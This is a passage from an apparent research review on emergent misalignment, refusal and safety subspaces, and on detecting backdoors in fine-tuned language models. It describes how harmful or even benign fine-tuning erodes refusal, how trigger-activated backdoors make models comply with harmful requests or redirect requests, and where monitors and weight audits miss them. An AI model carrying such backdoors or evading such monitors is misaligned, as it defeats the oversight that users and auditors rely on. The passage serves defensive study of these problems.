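| Medical and financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
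| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |

The close agreement in *Convergent Linear Representations* therefore seems to depend on the datasets being similar. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not include a random direction, so general disruption to the model could explain part of the rise.

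High cosines can also be misleading. A few directions dominate a model's activations on almost any text, so two unrelated behaviors can look similar because both involve them. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally, a step called whitening. After whitening, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine between any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice. Directions from repeated runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low cosines between datasets. The researchers conclude that misalignment has a small shared component and that most of each direction is specific to its training data.

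Gulati and Raval concluded instead that misalignment lies in about ten dimensions. They found that ten principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations. But they did not analyze how these activations differed from the original model's. Activations usually have a few dominant directions anyway, so the original model might have given a similar result.

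Their steering experiment is more informative. Subtracting the average difference between the fine-tuned and original activations reduced the misalignment score only from 70.7 to 50.4. At a neighboring setting, in layer 25, raising the steering strength from 1.1 to 1.7 brought the score from 55.3 back to 69.1. Fine-tuning on harmless data from an unrelated domain worked better, lowering the score to 40.8. An average difference captures only what changed in the same way on every prompt, so it would miss any part of the change that depends on the prompt.

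### Overlapping features as an explanation

Models appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This is possible only if feature directions overlap. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) proposes that emergent misalignment is a side effect of this overlap. If training strengthens one feature by 1, a harmful feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with that feature's direction rises by about 0.3.

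They tested this with sparse autoencoders in models from three families. Features linked to data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful features than features linked to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing random examples or examples that a judge model labeled harmful.

This explains why the choice of data matters, and it fits the distance effect that Li and colleagues measured. It may also explain a result in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026), which estimated how much each harmful example contributes to misalignment. The most influential examples overlapped only partly between models from different families, as one would expect if each model arranges its features differently.

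But the evidence doesn't distinguish superposition from the persona explanation. Features for bad advice and for villains may be close because the two often appear together in pretraining text, not because the model lacks room to keep them apart. Most of the misalignment also remained after the filtering. The distance between features in the original model cannot by itself explain why the same data has different effects under LoRA and full fine-tuning.

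### Forced by the adapter or found after full fine-tuning

A rank-1 adapter on one matrix can add only one vector at that point in the model, so researchers would find a single direction there whatever behavior the model had learned. Finding that one direction controls a model trained with rank-32 adapters on every matrix is more informative, because those adapters can change many directions. Full fine-tuning is the best test because it does not limit the rank of the weight changes. It is hard to judge how informative the GPT-4o results are because, as Drake and Eberstadt note, Wang and colleagues do not report whether their fine-tuning updated every weight.

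Drake and Eberstadt tested both methods on Qwen2.5 32B:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, rank-32 LoRA | Misaligned answers, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

When models are fine-tuned on insecure code, broad misalignment seems to depend on the LoRA adapter. Four of five LoRA runs became misaligned, while all five full fine-tuning runs showed almost no misalignment. The share of the update's energy along the misalignment direction was 3.7 times that of a random update for LoRA, and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Even the LoRA share is tiny, because a random update has well under a thousandth of its energy along any one of several thousand directions.

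Bad medical advice caused broad misalignment both with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, so the adapter can't be the reason. Drake and Eberstadt looked for a direction in the fully fine-tuned model. Ablating it in a group of late layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction had no effect. About half of the behavior therefore depended on one direction that the training method had not forced on the model. Ablating it in every layer reduced misaligned answers to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

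They also built an "evil" persona vector using the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues, without any misaligned fine-tuned model. Steering the original assistant model with this vector produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, but ablating it in the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. A vector that can make an aligned model give misaligned answers is not necessarily one that a misaligned model relies on, and an auditor who tested only by steering could not tell the two apart.

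## Whether safety training occupies its own subspace

A model may rely on the same direction for many behaviors. A behavior is concentrated if a few directions account for most of it, and those directions are specific to the behavior if they matter little for anything else. A behavior is localizable if both conditions hold. Suppose that deleting 5 of an update's 1,000 directions removes 90% of a behavior. The behavior is localizable if math accuracy falls by only 1%, but merely concentrated if math accuracy falls by 80%.

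Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new data is harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to summarize chats, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. If refusal had its own subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations), developers could keep later training out of it.

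### Early evidence for compact safety structure

Several findings from 2024 made a safety subspace plausible. Jain and colleagues studied how activations change along the strongest singular directions of safety updates. According to *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Jain's team found that safety fine-tuning changed the MLP weights only slightly, and that this change pushed unsafe inputs toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that the weights map to zero.

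Wei and colleagues looked for small groups of weights that are critical to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. This is good evidence that safety is concentrated in a small share of the weights. But freezing the critical weights did not keep a model safe during later fine-tuning, so training could undermine refusal through other weights.

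Arditi and colleagues found a single activation direction that strongly influences refusal. Suppressing it reduced refusal of harmful requests, and strengthening it made models refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore seems to control refusal in general, not only refusal of harmful requests.

The location of the critical weights also depends on the data used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding safety regions. They could not reproduce one method, and ran the other three on ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components selected with all ten sets by the number selected with any. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but fell sharply when they excluded components that also matter for ordinary requests. For example, it fell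 from 0.62 to 0.16 for a method that selects neurons in Llama 2 7B.

However, agreement among ten sets is a strict test. If each set were a random 1% of the weights, practically no weight would appear in all ten. One method that selected 1% of the weights scored 0.29, and 0.18 after the exclusion. A shared core therefore seems to exist, but its boundary varies between sets and much of it also supports ordinary skills.

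### Several directions for refusing

More recent work has found that refusal involves several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to give professional advice and to answer incomplete questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

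Strengthening any of the directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those from harmful requests produced moral judgments or warnings.

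Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain this pattern and found that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, though each also had more specialized ones. But the core did not account for every refusal. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, that the models could not carry out, or that were based on treating the models as human.

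*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal can occupy a cone of up to five dimensions in every model tested. Any combination of the cone's basis directions with nonnegative weights also controls refusal. Five dimensions are still very few compared with the thousands in the residual stream, so these results refine the evidence for concentration but don't overturn it.

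Safety training may not have created these directions. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refused some requests and that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models also worked in the base models. As with the persona features in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning may mostly strengthen what was already there.

### A test with projected updates

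Some defenses rely on the assumption that the safety subspace can be identified from the weight update that safety training produces. *LoX* (2025), for example, defines this subspace by the strongest output directions of that update, and proposes that later fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting those directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They obtained one candidate subspace for each model by subtracting the base weights from those of the released, aligned version. They obtained another by training the base model themselves on safe answers only. For each matrix, they placed the *k* strongest output directions of the update in the columns of U_k and formed the projection

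P_k = U_kU_kᵀ

They then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data, which gave a new update Δ, and built two edited models:

- W_aligned + P_kΔ keeps only the part of the new update inside the candidate subspace.
- W_aligned + (I − P_k)Δ removes that part and keeps the rest.

For example, let Δ have rows (3, 1) and (4, 2), and let the subspace contain only the first output direction. The first model keeps the row (3, 1), and the second keeps (4, 2). The energy-kept ratio is

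‖P_kΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where the double bars give a matrix's total size. In the example, the ratio is 10/30, or one third.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two random controls. One used *k* of the alignment update's singular directions, chosen at random, and the other used directions from a random matrix of the same shape. If the strongest alignment directions are specific to safety, they should matter more than random directions for harmful training, but not for mathematical training.

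### Useful and harmful learning use the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues made the useful update by training each aligned model on 20,000 math problems, then measured its accuracy on GSM8K. They made the harmful update by training each aligned model on 4,000 harmful answers. A judge model then scored the trained model's replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

The energy-kept ratio rose steadily with *k* and was about the same for the alignment directions and both controls. Neither the useful nor the harmful update was concentrated in the strongest alignment directions. But those directions had more effect on behavior. The table compares the strongest half of the alignment directions with an equal number from a random matrix:

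| Model | Math accuracy: before → full update | Math accuracy: strongest half / random | Harmfulness: before → full update | Harmfulness: strongest half / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% / 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
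| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |

In every model, the strongest alignment directions kept more of both the math gain and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are effective for learning in general and not specific to safety.

The strongest directions seem to amplify both math ability and harmfulness, but harmfulness somewhat more. On average, the strongest half kept 47% of the math gain and 54% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for random directions. These shares are rough because the accuracies are rounded and math and harmfulness are measured on different scales.

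In Llama 2 7B, the strongest 1% of alignment directions by themselves raised harmfulness only from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full harmful update raised it to 3.41. The harmful update was therefore not concentrated in a few of these directions either.

### Removing directions lowers both scores

In their next experiment, which was similar to a realistic defense, Ponkshe and colleagues made 20% of the math data harmful examples and tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting update. Removing more of the strongest alignment directions lowered both math accuracy and harmfulness. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but reduced accuracy faster, so it worked less well as a defense.

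The tables for the mixed data also show that, for Llama 3.2 1B, keeping only the strongest directions of the update reduced both the harm and the useful learning. The aligned model started at 13% math accuracy and a harmfulness score of 2.80, and the full update raised these to 37% and 3.60. Keeping the strongest half of the directions gave 25% and 3.05, and keeping the strongest 1% gave 14% and 2.84.

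Broader damage to the models does not explain these results. In the two Qwen models the researchers checked, general knowledge scores stayed almost constant, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts. The pattern also held when the researchers edited one layer at a time and when they trained a Llama 3.2 1B model for safety with DPO.

### Do safety and harmful updates overlap?

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates directly. For each update, they kept enough output directions to hold a chosen share of its energy. With these directions in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap between two updates is

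‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions kept. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger one, and 0 if the two are at right angles. Random subspaces in *d* dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/*d*.

Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on safety. Reversing an update does not change its subspace, so if both kinds of training acted through a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair among the alignment, harmful and useful updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates generally overlapped most.

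Some of that similarity may arise because both updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. This can't fully explain the results for the models that the researchers safety-tuned themselves, where the closest pair was the safety update and the later math update.

The researchers also compared activations on math questions and two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the math questions. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction, because the measure mostly reflects high-energy directions. Two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space have an overlap of about 0.24 by chance. One additional shared direction would raise the overlap by at most 0.002, even if it controlled every refusal.

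### What the experiments rule out

The study is strong evidence against the specific assumption that the strongest singular directions of an alignment update form a linear subspace devoted to safety. It found no such subspace in five models, and removing these directions did not selectively reduce harm.

The candidate subspaces had limitations. The alignment updates came from released models trained for much more than safety. For example, GSM8K accuracy rose from 21% in the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B to 47% in the aligned version, so it isn't surprising that the strongest directions also helped with math. The separate safety tuning was more specific but not very effective, lowering Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released aligned version scored 1.74. A more specific and more effective safety update might have given a different result, although defenses often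 use the general alignment update anyway.

The experiments also do not rule out other kinds of structure. Safety could depend on a nonlinear combination of directions, or on weights that matter only for particular inputs. It could also occupy a linear subspace that singular values do not reveal, as with the backdoors that Yang and colleagues studied.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along some activation directions can strongly influence refusal in a particular model. They argue only that this does not establish the existence of a stable subspace that encodes only safety, or one that survives further training.

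### Choosing the directions by their effects

Springer and colleagues chose directions by how sensitive safety is to changes in the weights. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safe behavior is approximately

½ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the model's probabilities for safe answers change in each direction. The researchers found that a few directions accounted for most of this sensitivity.

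They also explain why blocking these directions only once, before training, may fail. Even if the first training step is at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the training path toward them. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive subspace grows at least as fast as the square of training time *t*. The decline in safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as *t*⁴, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the decline by 16.

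This result covers only early training and assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safety behavior. In experiments on two small models, the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions mostly separated harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning, but not clearly after LoRA. Even if safety is highly sensitive to these directions, they may not be specific to it, since they could also be important for other skills.

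*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) instead chooses directions from the inputs, restricting each weight update so that ΔW·*x* is close to zero when *x* comes from a harmful prompt. The adapted matrix then gives nearly the same output on those prompts as before, wherever the alignment update's strongest directions lie. The protection covers only prompts with similar activations, and it can restrict useful learning if ordinary prompts share the same input directions.

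*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety features. It proves that this method can recover a safety subspace more accurately than working with the raw activations, where features are mixed. The proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of distinct concepts, so how well the result applies to real models depends on how well they fit that assumption.

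### A small correction can be selective

The results of Zhang, He and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that safety and skill must rise or fall together. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math data mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the model then answered 93.6% of harmful requests. After ten passes of training on a single example of a refusal, it answered 0.0% of them, while its math accuracy stayed at 84.7%.

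A weight change can therefore restore refusal without losing the new skill. This does not show where the original safety training is stored, because a correction can restore refusal through different weight changes than the original training made. The researchers report that 20 singular directions held 92% of the energy of the safety gradient, the weight change computed from the safety example. But a weight matrix's gradient on one text is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one per token, so a short text on any subject gives a low-rank gradient. A fair test of whether the low rank is specific to safety would compare the safety gradient with gradients from equally short harmless examples.

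*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produced directions nearly at right angles to the strongest directions of the original weights. The similarity between the two sets of directions was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This suggests that developers can add safety in relatively separate directions, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary safety training does so. New directions can still harm other skills, as the intruder dimensions did.

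### The best reply from defenders

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety and useful skills are entangled in the original weights, but argue that the entanglement depends partly on the coordinates used to describe those weights. For example, if safety depends only on the sum of two weights, freezing one does not protect safety, because training can still change the other. If the coordinates are instead the sum and the difference of the two weights, freezing the sum protects safety and leaves the difference free for learning.

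Their method runs harmful prompts with refusals through the model and finds the main directions U of each layer's input activations. It rewrites the weights as

W̃ = WU

This loses no information, since multiplying by Uᵀ restores W. The method then freezes the 10% of entries in W̃ that most affect the loss on refusals, and trains the rest. For Llama 2 7B Chat trained on math, the results were:

| Training | Successful attacks | Math accuracy |
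|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important entries frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important entries frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing important entries. The new coordinates reduced the attack success rate by another 2.3 percentage points but lowered math accuracy by 1.4 points. They made a larger difference in a Llama 2 7B model that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves. The attack success rate was 18.4% with half of the entries frozen in the original coordinates, and 14.7% with 10% frozen in the new coordinates.

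In five other models, the method lowered attack success and raised task accuracy compared with training all weights. This is the best evidence that safety can be protected without an equal loss of useful learning. But the researchers chose learning rates separately for each method, which could affect both scores.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from concentration. In Llama 2 7B Chat, freezing only 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10%. This may be because safety depends on very few entries in the new coordinates, but the change of coordinates could also help by itself. Common optimizers such as AdamW adjust each coordinate separately, so a rotation can change the updates even when the data is the same and nothing is frozen. Training in the new coordinates without freezing any entries would show how much the rotation helps by itself.

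The method also needs examples of the behavior it protects, which an auditor looking for an unknown behavior lacks.

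## Finding hidden behaviors by comparing a model with its original

An auditor without examples of a hidden behavior can still look for what fine-tuning changed if the original model is available. This approach, called model diffing, compares the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or their next-token probabilities. Comparing weights is attractive for finding backdoors because the weights contain the backdoor even when no test prompt contains the trigger.

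### A monitor built from the update

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest singular directions of the update to monitor a fine-tuned model as it runs:

1. In each layer, take the updates to the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each update, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and any token's activation.
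4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

If the cosine with one direction stays between −0.10 and 0.15 on ordinary conversations, the monitor flags a prompt that raises it to 0.40. It can do this without anyone knowing what the direction means or having seen the trigger before.

False alarms should become rarer as the monitor sees more normal inputs. After *n* − 1 of them, the next one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new low for a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

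2*t*/*n*

For 1,000 directions and 45,000 normal inputs, this is 4.4%. The measured rates were lower, probably because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once. The monitor also ignores values that fall outside a range by less than 0.01.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered prompts by the time the model had answered, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The 93% is an average that includes models saved early in training, before the backdoor had fully formed.

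In the ninth setup, a LoRA model with several triggers, the monitor flagged only 67%. Common trigger words explain little of the gap. The triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and may have widened the normal ranges, but the monitor still flagged only 70% on a model retrained with rarer trigger words.

The results varied more for models trained to forget a topic, where the monitor had to flag questions about that topic:

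| What the training tried to remove | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |
| Facts about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge | 36% | 0.74% |

Changing the activations along the monitored directions restored some of the suppressed knowledge. The third model, which had the lowest detection rate, recovered 77% of its original performance on biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions. The changes were least effective on the Harry Potter model. A direction can therefore help control a behavior even when monitoring it does not reliably detect that behavior.

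The comparison with the original model also matters. When the researchers used the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model.

### Auditing a model before anyone uses it

The monitor gives no warning until somebody uses the trigger. To inspect models in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, another language model summarized the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest.

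Some of these summaries matched the models' actual behavior. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions in Qwen, but only one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The model with the highest count did use emoji most often, but the counts didn't reflect the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

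OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also compare the directions with that data. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although these made up only about 0.1% of the sampled examples. No direction concerned political content, which made up 2–4%. The strongest directions therefore don't reliably show what the main training topics were.

This kind of audit also can't find a backdoor unless the trigger occurs in the conversations. The monitor's calibration data, however, must not contain triggered prompts, because they would make the backdoor look normal.

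### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the matrices that read that token's activation should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method measures this for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Run the original model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, and record the average activation *x* that enters each layer.
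2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights, in the matrices that read the residual stream. Multiply *x* by this difference and measure the size of the result, σ.
3. Repeat the second step for every pair among five or more other clean fine-tunes. This gives the token's normal average μ and standard deviation *s*.
4. Compute the calibrated score (σ − μ)/*s*, and keep the token's highest score across five early layers.

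The method then reports the top-ranked token that consists of letters and has at least three of them.

Clean fine-tunes are necessary because all fine-tunes of a model tend to act strongly on the same tokens. Suppose one token scores 10 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 9 with a standard deviation of 1. Another token scores 4, and clean fine-tunes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first token has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher calibrated score, 6 against 1. Khilar tried both scores in three cases, and each time only the calibrated score found the trigger. The clean fine-tunes did not have to come from the same task.

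Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers. The method returned a token that was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which each have about 360 million weights. For example, it returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the 14 exclude these because those models had learned the underlying task poorly.

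A token might score highly because it was common in the training prompts, even if it triggers nothing. To test this, Khilar added decoy phrases that appeared in the training data as often as the trigger but came with correct answers. But the decoys share words with the trigger. "Ledger" is in the trigger and two decoys, so it appeared in about three times as many prompts as a word found in only one decoy.

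In an earlier development test, three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" were each compared with the original model, and the token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw score. In a twin trained on the same phrases but only with correct answers, it ranked 107th. So the backdoor raised the token's rank, although the token was also near the top of the vocabulary in the harmless twin.

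### Restoring the weights that gave the trigger away

To test whether the scanned weights carried the backdoor, Khilar reset all of them to their original values. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The scan covers only the reading matrices in five layers, so the reset left many other changed weights in place.

Resetting more layers at once suggests that roughly the first eight layers carry the behavior redundantly. No block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the behavior. When Khilar reset layers in order, removing it required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The trigger was therefore easy to read in weights that weren't necessary for the backdoor.

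The recovered token was more useful for removing the backdoor than the location was. In 17 development models, a rank-1 edit that removed the token's direction from weights in the first six layers cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 14%, whereas another round of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. But an auditor who knows the token may not need to edit the weights. Across six triggers, deleting the token from every prompt reduced the average success rate to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit.

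The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. In one test, two of six clean models gave false positives because they were trained at a quarter of the calibration models' learning rate. Rescaling all updates to the same size removed both false positives, and every backdoor was still detected. Khilar did not test the calibrated score on any model with more than 0.5 billion weights.

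### A one-page summary of the weight change

Knowing a backdoor's trigger token doesn't reveal what the backdoor does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the effect instead. A script wrote a one-page summary of the weight change, and a language model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed the summary. The models under review were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

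The script relies on a technique called the logit lens. A language model has one output vector per token, and it scores each token by comparing that vector with its final activation. One can compare any other direction in the residual stream with the same vectors to see which tokens it favors. The script does this for two kinds of change:

- **Strong directions.** It lists the tokens that align best with the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update.
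- **The last MLP.** It feeds single tokens to the last MLP of both models and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned version raises most.

One row on one page, for example, showed that the update favored "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. The reviewer also received six ordinary coding tasks and a short description of what the update should change. It never received output from the suspect model.

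The second part of the page was needed because the strong directions missed much of the change. They held only 15–19% of the energy of a typical MLP update in three development models, and they revealed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models. This is a practical consequence of the long tail of weaker directions that Altaf measured.

The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models with backdoors and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). Its verdicts depended on the rows about the redirect. After Bulut removed those rows, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows was missing. When the description allowed the redirect, it flagged only one.

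The language model may not be essential. Given the same page, a simple script that looks for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Its accuracy across all the tests was about four points lower, which could be due to chance. The page works best for the kind of change it was designed for. The reviewer found 6 of the 15 models that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. In a small check on Gemma 3 1B, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

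### When low rank doesn't help

Bulut also tested 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, and the reviewer found none of the backdoors. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP was the same in both models and the second part of the page was empty.

In the first part, a form of "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages, even though adapters of rank 8 or 16 should have made the search easier by leaving an auditor few directions to inspect. Low rank doesn't ensure that those directions correspond to recognizable words. Later layers may transform what the attention matrices add before it affects the output.

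Running the models worked much better. Bulut gave both models the six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model made at least twice as likely at each point. This took twelve runs and no trigger. The same reviewer then read a page of these results:

| Models flagged | From the weight summary | From the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
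| Backdoored, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The advantage in detection could be due to chance for full fine-tuning, but it is far too large to be chance for LoRA. The output comparison works because the backdoor makes "invalid" somewhat more likely even without the trigger. The six tasks also resembled those on which the backdoor acts, and an auditor who knew nothing about the hidden behavior could not ensure such a resemblance.

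### Classifiers trained on many examples

One can also train a classifier on the updates of many clean and backdoored models instead of interpreting the weights. Khilar describes one such detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. This kind of classifier outputs only a label or a score, which doesn't identify the trigger or the behavior. Building the training set also requires planting many backdoors of a known kind.

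These classifiers seem to do worse on larger models. Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which one such classifier scored 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 at 7 billion. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing would give 0.5. The classification thresholds also did not transfer between model sizes. TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

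Spare capacity may be one reason, since Huster and colleagues suggested that poisoning is easier to hide in models with more of it. Detection can still be inaccurate on small models. Bulut describes a language model trained to read the raw weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It flagged 94% of the backdoored transformers but also 20% of the clean ones.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

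To compare activations, an auditor has to choose some text, and one might expect it to have to resemble the hidden training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that random web pages are often enough. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and, at each position *j*, average the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

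δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

To interpret δⱼ, they then insert it into the model's activations on a short neutral prompt and record which tokens the model predicts next. They also use δⱼ to steer the fine-tuned model while it answers ordinary requests. One model had been trained on false facts about baking. When they added δⱼ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

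The study covered 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a game in which they had to keep a word secret. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

To check that the differences were informative, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe each model's training. A second model, which knew the true answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models:

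| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires only the general idea, such as the topic of the false facts. The method therefore usually revealed the general idea, but much less often the details. None of these models needed a trigger, so the results don't show how well the method finds backdoors.

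### Why narrow training leaves a strong trace

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents are about baking, a model can predict each one slightly better by representing baking whatever the input. Nothing in the training data penalizes this constant shift, so it also appears when the model processes random web pages.

They tested this by removing the shift. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. In three models from different families, this made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse, so the shift had been helping there. In two of the three, it improved predictions on unrelated text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so the test was inconclusive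 for unrelated text.

More varied training data weakened the trace, which also supports this explanation. Adding one unrelated text for every ten documents about the false facts reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, sometimes learned the facts less well from the mixed data, so weaker learning may account for part of the reduction.

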